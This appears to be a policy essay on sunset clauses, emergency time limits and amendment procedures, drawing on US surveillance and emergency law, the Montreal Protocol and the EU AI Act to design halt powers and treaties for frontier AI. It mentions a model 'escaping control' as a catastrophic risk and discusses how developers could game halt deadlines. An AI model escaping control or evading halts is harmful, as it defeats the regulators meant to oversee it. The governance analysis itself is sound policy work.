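The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with the government or one another. Congress set it to expire after ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill has since extended it to 11 December 2026, and industry groups want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

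Paul has also been central to this dispute, now as chair of the Senate committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he refuses a long extension unless it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The responsible House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew the law for ten years, but the full House had not taken up the bill by October 2026.

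So far the damage seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of cybersecurity companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies that already have lawyers and data links in place can wait out a six-week lapse, but a company still considering whether to set them up may decide not to. Ranchordás's reply about planning doesn't help here, because a fixed date makes planning easier only if people can guess what will happen on it.

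The short renewals have also failed to update the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence and that some observers want wider definitions. Daniel wants them to cover distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Expiry dates are supposed to prompt such changes, but a legislature that is always a few weeks from the next lapse tends to extend the date and leave the rest of the law unchanged. Daniel would prefer a medium-term extension of the existing text, to give Congress time to revise it.

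One of the pending Senate bills would have extended the legal protections retroactively to the weeks when the law was not in force. That is a sensible repair for a liability law, because a later statute can cancel a lawsuit. It would not work for an inspection law, because nobody can go back and test a model before its release.

### Surveillance under Section 702

Congress has used expiry dates to much greater effect with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The messages they collect include those between targets and people in the United States, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search these messages for information about Americans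 without a warrant.

Section 702 began with a 180-day law that Congress passed in August 2007 and that expired in February 2008. Its replacement, passed in July 2008, also had an expiry date, as has every renewal since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress has generally changed the section through these renewals.

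The January 2018 renewal required rules for searching the collected data. The April 2024 renewal banned the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target and required the FBI to set penalties for improper searches. It also widened the government's powers by requiring more kinds of company to cooperate and allowing the agencies to collect intelligence about drug trafficking. Supporters of an AI regulator should expect the same mixture of new limits and new powers, since a bill that has to pass attracts people who want to add powers as well as those who want to remove them.

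FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal of the surveillance law can't explain the whole drop, because searches had already roughly halved in 2023. The FBI had tightened its own procedures, perhaps partly because it knew that Congress would soon vote on the renewal. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 law and finds supporters and critics still arguing over how to interpret the numbers.

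After earlier renewals, the authority lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026. In April, Republicans who wanted more privacy protection had defeated extensions of five years and 18 months. Congress then passed two short extensions, the second for 45 days by 261 votes to 111 in the House, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a further three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a dispute over the appointment of an acting director had ended a deal between the parties.

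Surveillance did not stop, because a transition clause in the original law keeps any order in force at the time of the lapse valid until it expires. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time and had last done so in March, so collection can probably continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) considers whether companies might now refuse to cooperate, and notes that the transition clause preserves both their legal protection and the court's power to compel them. In 2008 the special court held that it could still enforce an order against a company after the 180-day law had expired.

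Congress had not restored the Section 702 authority by 4 December 2026. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked it to do so, and more than 25 civil society groups opposed adding an extension to the annual defence bill without a proper debate (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to pass the extension in the last weeks of the old Congress, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

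The transition clause prevented an abrupt gap, but it also reduced the pressure on legislators to act. Legislators who know that nothing will happen for nine months can wait for a better moment. That drawback may be acceptable in AI, because a similar clause would keep an order barring a dangerous model from the market in force after the law behind it lapsed.

But the clause would need careful drafting. The surveillance court approves whole categories of collection, so the agencies can keep working as their targets change. An AI regulator that issued orders about individual models would have no order covering a model finished the week after the lapse. It could avoid this gap with yearly orders that covered every model above a stated capability or compute threshold.

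### The independent counsel

The independent counsel law is the best American example of a sunset clause that worked as its advocates intended. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, so that presidents could not control investigations of their own officials. When the Attorney General found sufficient grounds, a panel of judges appointed an outside prosecutor. The law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it.

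Congress renewed the independent counsel law in 1983 and 1987. By 1992 an independent counsel had spent six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Senate Republicans blocked another renewal. The law lapsed for 18 months. Congress revived it in June 1994, and another independent counsel, Kenneth Starr, then investigated President Clinton, first over a property deal and later over his affair with a White House intern. The investigation led to Clinton's impeachment in 1998.

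By 1999 both parties had seen the law used against a president of their own. The Justice Department opposed renewal, and Starr told a Senate committee that Congress should let the law expire. It ended on 30 June 1999, but investigations already under way could continue.

Legislators had two decades of evidence by then, and investigations had hurt both parties, so neither could expect to gain by keeping the law. This was partly luck, because if every investigation had concerned one party, the other might have insisted on renewing the law. An AI regulator might produce similarly one-sided evidence if most of its orders happened to concern one company.

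The problem that the law was meant to solve remained after it expired. The Justice Department replaced independent counsels with special counsels, whom the Attorney General appoints and can dismiss for good cause. They are easier to control and therefore less independent of the president. If an independent AI regulator lapsed because it had been too aggressive, the executive might similarly take over its work. Critics would be rid of the regulator, but its replacement would be easier for a president to capture.

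### Expiry and review in AI laws and bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included an expiry date in their September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy for the most advanced AI systems, and developers could not release such a system without taking part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within a year and update it annually. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

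Gersen and Ranchordás recommend something close to this pairing of a temporary programme with a duty to report. Seven years is long for AI, but the early report would let Congress act sooner. It is riskier that the programme ends by default unless it is renewed. If a senator delayed the renewal, as Paul did with the chemical rules, developers could release untested systems from the day the programme ended. An automatic one-year extension would reduce that risk without making the programme permanent.

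Debate over the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, the three bills of late 2026, has focused much more on what their new regulator could do than on when its powers should end. Every future president would inherit a permanent power to block models, while a temporary power could lapse because Congress neglected to renew it.

If Congress adds an expiry date to one of these bills, it should decide when the term begins. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. If a three-year term ran from the day the president signed the act, those measures would operate for only 18 months. A review as slow as the one in Texas would have to start before inspectors had done any work worth reviewing. Counting the term from the day the measures take effect would avoid this.

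California's frontier-AI law has no expiry date, so it cannot lapse by accident. From January 2027, the state's technology department must review every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still make sense, and recommend changes to the legislature. If the legislature ignores the advice, the definitions stay the same, and the law's compute threshold could remain in place long after it had stopped identifying the most dangerous models. The European Union also relies on periodic reviews for its AI Act.

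New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no expiry date either. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large AI developers and publish annual reports. Illinois will require independent audits of such developers every year from 2028. The auditors will check whether companies comply, not whether the law is still worth having, but their findings would be useful to anyone reviewing it.

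Permanence is easier to defend for the disclosure duties in these state laws than for a power to halt development. An unnecessary ban could keep a useful medical system off the market for years, which is a greater harm than the money wasted on an unnecessary report. A permanent disclosure law would also give legislators the evidence they need to decide whether to renew a stronger, temporary power.

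Some federal proposals would instead set an expiry date for a ban on state AI regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Senators discussed a five-year version, then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years.

In these proposals, a lapse would have the opposite effect. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so companies that favored the ban would have to win a vote to renew it. This makes a temporary ban less one-sided than a permanent one, but a lot can happen before it ends. Ten years before the House vote, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer.

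The end of a ban could also be abrupt. Federal law normally makes a conflicting state law unenforceable without repealing it, so old state laws could take effect again on the day the ban expired, including some that legislatures no longer supported. States could also pass new laws during the ban and set them to start on the same day. Congress could make the change less abrupt by requiring states to confirm which laws they meant to enforce, perhaps six months before the ban ended. Companies would then know which laws to expect, and state legislators would have to decide whether laws written several years earlier still suited the technology.

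## Time limits on emergency powers

An AI regulator may need to stop a training run or withdraw a model within hours, before it can prove the danger is real. It will sometimes be wrong, so legislators will want each halt to be short. Other emergency powers have usually had time limits, and how well those limits worked has depended mostly on who could extend them.

### The National Emergencies Act

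In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a formal state of emergency for 40 years. Four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and about 470 laws gave the president special powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both chambers and no presidential signature.

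An emergency ends unless it is renewed, but the president who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them, and needs only to issue a brief notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and by November 2025 presidents of both parties had renewed it 46 times. About 50 emergencies were in force at the end of 2025, most supporting economic sanctions. For four decades Congress ignored its duty to consider a vote every six months on ending each emergency.

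Congress lost the power to end a national emergency by majority vote alone because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the government suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives reversed that decision by passing a resolution on its own, as the law then allowed. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The ruling undermined the part of the National Emergencies Act that let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

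A president who wants to keep an emergency in force now needs the support of only a third of one chamber of Congress. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress first ended an emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, when President Biden signed one ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it.

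Congress could regain its control without violating the Chadha ruling. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a 2019 bill by Senator Mike Lee that did not pass, would have ended each new emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. This is constitutional because the original statute would end the emergency without a later vote. Either chamber could then stop an emergency by refusing to extend it.

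### The Enabling Act

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag, the elected chamber, passed it by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. The police had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers lined the building during the vote.

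The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. It also protected the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states. By July 1933 the government had banned all parties except the Nazis, and in February 1934 it abolished the Reichsrat despite the Act's terms. A Reichstag made up of Nazis and their chosen guests extended the Act in 1937 and 1939. In May 1943 Hitler extended it indefinitely by decree. The Allies repealed it in September 1945.

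An expiry date restrains the holder of a power only if the body that decides on renewal is independent of that holder. The German case also shows that the body must remain independent until that date. In March 1933 the Reichstag had 94 members willing to vote publicly against Hitler, but four years later it had none, because the government had used its emergency powers to remove them.

An AI regulator's halt power is far narrower and could not be used to abolish a parliament, but it could have the same weakness. If a president could dismiss the members of the panel that reviewed halts, the panel might approve every extension the president wanted. Its members should therefore have fixed terms, and nobody should be able to replace them during a halt.

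### The Coronavirus Act

Most of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on schedule. Parliament passed it in March 2020 after a few days of debate and set most of its provisions to expire after two years. Every six months, the House of Commons voted on whether to keep the temporary provisions. If it had voted no, ministers would have had 21 days to end them.

Ministers ended some provisions early, including 12 in July 2021 and several more that winter. Most of the rest expired in March 2022, but ministers extended a few for six months, mainly so that courts could keep holding hearings by video. Although the government had a majority in the Commons, it had to answer to MPs every six months, and it seems to have preferred dropping powers it no longer used to defending them.

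The six-monthly votes were a weaker check than they looked because the Commons could only keep or reject all the temporary provisions together. An MP who wanted to end the power to detain people who might be infectious also had to vote against help with sick pay. Prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under the detention power and found that every one had been wrongly brought. The Commons approved renewal by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and held no recorded vote in October 2021. To avoid bundling decisions in this way, each vote on an AI halt should concern only one model or training run.

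The Act's expiry also left in place the power ministers had used to impose lockdowns in England, because that power came from a 1984 public health law with no end date. A time limit on an AI regulator's power to halt a model would be just as easy to avoid if the government could stop the same model under another law.

### What the American proposals allow

The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, has the most detailed rules on how long a halt may last. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the bill with him, has since put forward a revised version without him. The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident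 such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if there was no time. It would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. A halt lasting a full year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals:

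45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days

This is stricter than the National Emergencies Act, because the Secretary would have to publish the reasons for every renewal, with some redactions, and a court could review them. But the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would still decide on each renewal. No court could hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the provisional order expired without a final order, the developer could challenge it only on constitutional grounds.

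The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem Britain had with its lockdown law. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, well before most of its other measures took effect. The sponsors' statement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" but does not specify how long a halt could last. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the government could keep a model off the market by withholding approval, without having to renew an order.

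Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would involve a court from the start. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on roughly the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. A judge is more independent than a cabinet member, though Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to stop.

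Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments to be able to block risky training, though he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This wait would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model, so it is a routine limit on the pace of development rather than an emergency halt.

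### Who should extend a halt, and by what majority

The regulator should issue the first halt order on its own, because nobody else can act within hours. That order can be short, since the regulator may have had only a few hours to examine the evidence. Fourteen days would give the regulator time to run basic tests and the developer time to reply. A judge could then extend the halt to 60 days if the evidence supported it. After that, an expert panel could extend it by up to 90 days at a time. Different institutions should appoint the panel's members so that neither the president nor the industry could control it. In an international body, a state should have no veto over extending a halt that inspectors had imposed on its project.

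Each further extension could need a larger majority. South Africa's constitution does this for states of emergency. The first declaration lasts at most 21 days, the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, and every later extension needs 60 per cent. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), in which the required share rises to 60, then 70, then 80 per cent.

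An invented example shows how far the required majority should rise. Suppose nine panel members vote independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of supporting an extension if the danger remains and a 40 per cent chance if it has passed.

| Votes needed | Chance of extending a justified halt | Chance of extending an unjustified halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 6 of 9 | 99% | 10% |
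| 7 of 9 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 8 of 9 | 77% | 0.4% |

Raising the requirement for an extension from five of nine votes to seven prevents most unjustified extensions and makes a justified halt only slightly more likely to lapse. Raising it to eight prevents few more and makes a justified halt much more likely to lapse. The gains would be smaller in practice because real panel members read the same evidence and influence one another, but seven of nine still looks like a sensible maximum.

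Requiring a larger majority for each extension has a more basic problem. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is no safer after ten months than on the first day, but the rising threshold could eventually allow its release. If the danger is lasting, the regulator should use the emergency period to seek an ordinary prohibition, with a full hearing and no expiry date. Otherwise it would have to keep renewing an emergency order for years, as US presidents have done with the emergency over Iran.

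The regulator should publish its reasons each time it extends a halt, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A developer should be able to challenge the halt in court from the first day. Filing a lawsuit should not automatically suspend the halt, because a developer could then restart a dangerous system just by suing.

Compensation would make regulators more careful about weak cases. The FRONTIER Act provides none, and American developers would probably struggle to get any under the Constitution. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. The cost of a halt could be large. If a company had 100,000 chips idle and each cost $2 an hour, a 45-day halt would cost it:

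100,000 × $2 × 24 × 45 = $216 million

If the government paid compensation whenever a danger turned out to be unreal, a regulator with a small budget might hesitate to halt anything. It would be better to pay only when a court found that the regulator had no reasonable basis for the halt, and to take the money from general government funds. The payment should cover idle equipment and wages but not lost profits, which nobody can estimate reliably in such a fast-moving market.

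### Waiting out a short halt

A developer might simply wait out a short halt. Training software regularly saves copies of an unfinished model, so the company could resume the run where it had stopped, with the danger unchanged. It could work on other things in the meantime. When Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, Amodei said that smaller-scale research would continue.

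A company that waited would still fall behind if its rivals were free to carry on. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete grows by about a third in 45 days and more than doubles in 135. A company that could fix the problem in two weeks would usually prefer that to waiting. This incentive disappears if the regulator halts every developer at once, or if the company cannot fix the problem.

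The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give developers an unnecessary incentive to delay. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order, because that is possible only while the provisional order is in force. If the department missed day 45, it could not issue a new provisional order, and so could not stop the same activity again, until the facts had materially changed. A developer could make this more likely by requesting the hearing on the last day and sending the department a mass of documents to read.

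Legislators could fix this by letting a judge extend a provisional order once, for perhaps 30 days, if the department needed more time. The rule against repeated orders would still stop the Secretary from renewing a weak provisional order indefinitely.

Testing deadlines can also be exploited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which developers could release a model if government evaluators had not finished testing it in time. The testing requirement would then depend on the evaluators' capacity to meet the deadline. In an emergency halt, the clock should stop whenever the developer withholds the model or the records that evaluators need. It should keep running when the evaluators cause the delay, or the regulator could prolong any halt by working slowly.

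Each order should also state what the developer must fix and how the regulator will test the repair. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to set out the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must end a halt early once the developer meets those conditions. If the developer has not tried to meet them, the panel should treat that as a strong reason to extend the halt.

A developer might also try to move the dangerous abilities into a new model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would cover modified versions of the halted model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. It would not cover a new model trained from scratch with the same method, unless the Secretary added that model to the order. The regulator would therefore need access to the developer's other training runs during the halt to spot such a model before the developer finished it.

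## Changing the rules while the institution stays in force

Members can often fix an oversight body without leaving or closing it. For example, if a compute threshold bans harmless training, they can raise the threshold. Whether they do this in time depends on how many members have to agree, and that number should differ between parts of the regime.

### Purpose, governance and technical settings

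Changing a treaty's purpose should require every member's consent. States join a treaty for its purpose, such as preventing AI that nobody can control, so a new purpose makes it a new agreement. If members turned an inspectorate into a joint project to build AI, a state that had agreed only to inspections would be helping to run something it might have refused to join.

Governance rules determine who votes, who appoints the inspectors and who pays. A state trying to capture the body would want to change these rules most, because one successful vote could make all its later votes easier to win. Changing them should therefore require a large majority that includes most of the countries without advanced AI. Requiring unanimity would go too far, since a state that had already captured the body could then veto any change that would loosen its control.

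Technical settings, such as compute thresholds and the number of chips that triggers an inspection, become outdated fastest because a fixed threshold gets laxer as algorithms improve. Experts should be able to adjust these settings quickly, provided the members can overrule their changes.

A change that is technical in form can still alter a treaty's purpose. Raising a training limit a thousandfold, for example, would in effect end the treaty. Drafters could let the experts change a threshold by no more than a factor of three between members' votes on it. This limit has to cover the total change since the last vote, because three separate triplings would raise the threshold 27-fold.

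### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

The Montreal Protocol has the best-tested procedure for changing technical limits. It lets the parties "adjust" their limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a new ratification. The treaty's own administrative office publishes the current rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*. An adjustment goes through these steps:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs, at least every four years.
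2. The Secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out.

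No parliament has to approve the new limit, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined. The parties have reached every adjustment by consensus, but a government that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out.

Under the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the heaviest users could block a change together. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities, which gave developing countries as a group the power to block a change too.

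Adjustments can change limits only on chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

In June 1990 the parties used both procedures at the same meeting in London. They used an adjustment to replace a planned 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and an amendment to add further chemicals. The adjustment took effect just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The amendment took effect in 1992, but the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* shows that not every party had ratified it and the three amendments that followed until 2014. Long before then, the parties had used another adjustment to bring the developed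 countries' deadline forward to 1996.

The most recent amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons. These are refrigerants that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the negotiations took seven years and that 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the result ten years later. In 2016 consumption of these chemicals was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Over seven years, growth at that pace multiplies consumption by:

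1.10⁷ = 1.9 to 1.15⁷ = 2.7

World production and consumption peaked in 2023, so the amendment still seems to be working. A similar delay in adding a new kind of AI training to a treaty could do much more harm.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure can loosen limits as well as tighten them. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. Nearly all of them tightened the limits, but one in 2018 loosened them slightly by letting developed countries keep using small amounts of one group of chemicals to service old fire-protection equipment and for a few other purposes.

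By November 2026 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had eliminated almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they control, according to a Czech environment ministry statement on Agris.cz. The adjustment procedure was only partly responsible, because chemical companies had also found substitutes and a special fund paid developing countries to switch. Large AI training runs have no safer substitute that is equally capable, so governments would have stronger reasons to resist a majority decision.

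An AI treaty would also need a faster version of this procedure. With the two six-month waits, a formal proposal takes a year to come into effect, and the experts may already have spent much longer producing the evidence. Two weeks' notice and immediate effect would suit a compute threshold better.

The double majority can also give a single country a veto. If changing an AI treaty required a majority of the countries with the most advanced AI, and only the United States and China qualified, both would have to agree, so either could block any change, including a tighter limit. The two countries might, however, refuse to join on other terms.

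### Review conferences and consensus

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention normally hold a conference every five years to review how each treaty is working. They adopt conclusions by consensus, which are political commitments and do not change the treaty's text. Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT has never been amended. An amendment would need approval from a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

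The 2026 NPT conference ended after four weeks without agreement on an eight-page document. The Arms Control Association reports that one paragraph said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document forward for adoption.

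At the NPT review conferences, the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That will be difficult, because the states in a regional dispute are the most determined to raise it. Adopting separate decisions on separate subjects would be more practical. A dispute over Taiwan could then block one decision at an AI conference without stopping the members from updating a compute threshold.

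The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its parties have tried to compensate through review conferences. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The exchange has helped, but in most years fewer than half of the parties have taken part. In December 2001, on the last day of another review conference, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had been negotiating a binding inspection system. The conference adjourned and resumed a year later with a much more modest programme. The parties have not agreed on binding inspections at any review conference since then.

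Consensus has worked better for interpreting the convention than for adding to it. The convention bans any biological agent that has no peaceful justification, so it has no list of germs to keep up to date. Successive conferences have confirmed that it covers new scientific techniques. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also includes a general promise, alongside its numerical limits, not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The promise would still apply if a new method made the limits useless, but members would be more likely to disagree about whether someone had broken it.

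### Corrections under the EU AI Act

The European Union can change the main rules of its AI Act only through its full legislative procedure. The Act lets the European Commission change some technical parts by itself through delegated acts, which are binding rules adopted under a power that the legislature has lent it. The Commission can use these acts to change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and to add to the list of high-risk uses of AI, within broad areas that the Act already names, such as employment and education.

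The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can each block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power before that deadline. Because the power renews by default, the Commission could still change the thresholds during a deadlock.

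The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must evaluate the whole Act and propose amendments if necessary.

European legislators had to correct the Act well before the first full evaluation. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The Commission had no delegated power to move the date, so in November 2025 it proposed an amendment. The duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

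The Parliament and the governments preferred certainty, so in May 2026 their negotiators agreed to make those two final deadlines the fixed starting dates. They also agreed to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, so the bill both loosened and tightened the Act. They had little time, because the original duties would begin in August unless an amendment was in force by then.

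Companies could hardly follow standards that did not exist, so there was a good case for a delay. But legislators were postponing the rules without evidence of how well they would have worked, and civil society groups called the proposal a rollback of protections. The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A longer delay therefore exempts more systems.

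A founding text that sets a start date should also let somebody postpone that date once, for a short, fixed period, if the necessary standards are missing. Members could then correct the timetable without reopening the whole agreement.

### Fast technical changes in the MIRI draft

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI puts a Coalition Technical Body of experts under an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The body proposes changes to definitions and inspection methods, and each Council member can veto its decisions. It can also test models trained within the treaty's limits to learn how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. The body is the draft's equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's expert panels.

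In urgent cases the technical body's head, the Director-General, can change training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research at once. These changes last 30 days and then end unless the Council approves them. Suppose somebody published an invention as important as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. To keep the limit equally strict, the Director-General would have to lower it from 10²⁴ operations to:

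10²⁴ ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³

The Director-General could impose the new limit on the day of the discovery. Thirty days later, though, either the United States or China could end it by withholding approval, and the country better placed to use the invention would be tempted to. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then impose the same limit for another 30 days.

The draft also doesn't restrict the emergency power to tightening limits. The power applies where "inaction poses a security risk", so a Director-General might argue that a rival outside the treaty posed such a risk and that members needed a higher limit to keep up. The members themselves should decide whether to raise a limit, so the text should allow the Director-General only to tighten limits.

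The technical body can grant exceptions for harmless uses without changing the general limit. For example, it could allow a medical system to exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision, unless a Council member objected. Such an exception corrects an overly strict rule with less risk than raising the limit for everyone.

Changes to the treaty's purposes or governance need an amendment under Article XIV. The Council sends its proposal to all the parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once every Council member agrees. The other parties may suggest amendments but can't vote on them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, by contrast, an amendment ordinarily doesn't bind a party that has not accepted it. The United States and China could rewrite the treaty for every other member, and a member that objected could avoid the changes only by leaving and giving up its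 large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. That is a good reason to require both countries' consent, but it doesn't explain why their consent should be enough. The agreement could also require two thirds of the other parties to approve any amendment to its purpose or governance, while leaving technical changes to the two countries.

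The Council would hold a review conference every three years, with all parties invited. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the usual five years because AI changes quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter still. If their research ban failed to slow algorithmic progress, the technical body would have to tighten the limit several times between conferences.

### Deciding when the limits can loosen

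The MIRI draft has no formal test for lifting its limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Older treaties are little help in wording such a test. Finke examined nine arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified a particular achievement that would end the treaty.

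Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks whether the members have dealt with the danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability** is how clearly all the members can see that somebody has met it.
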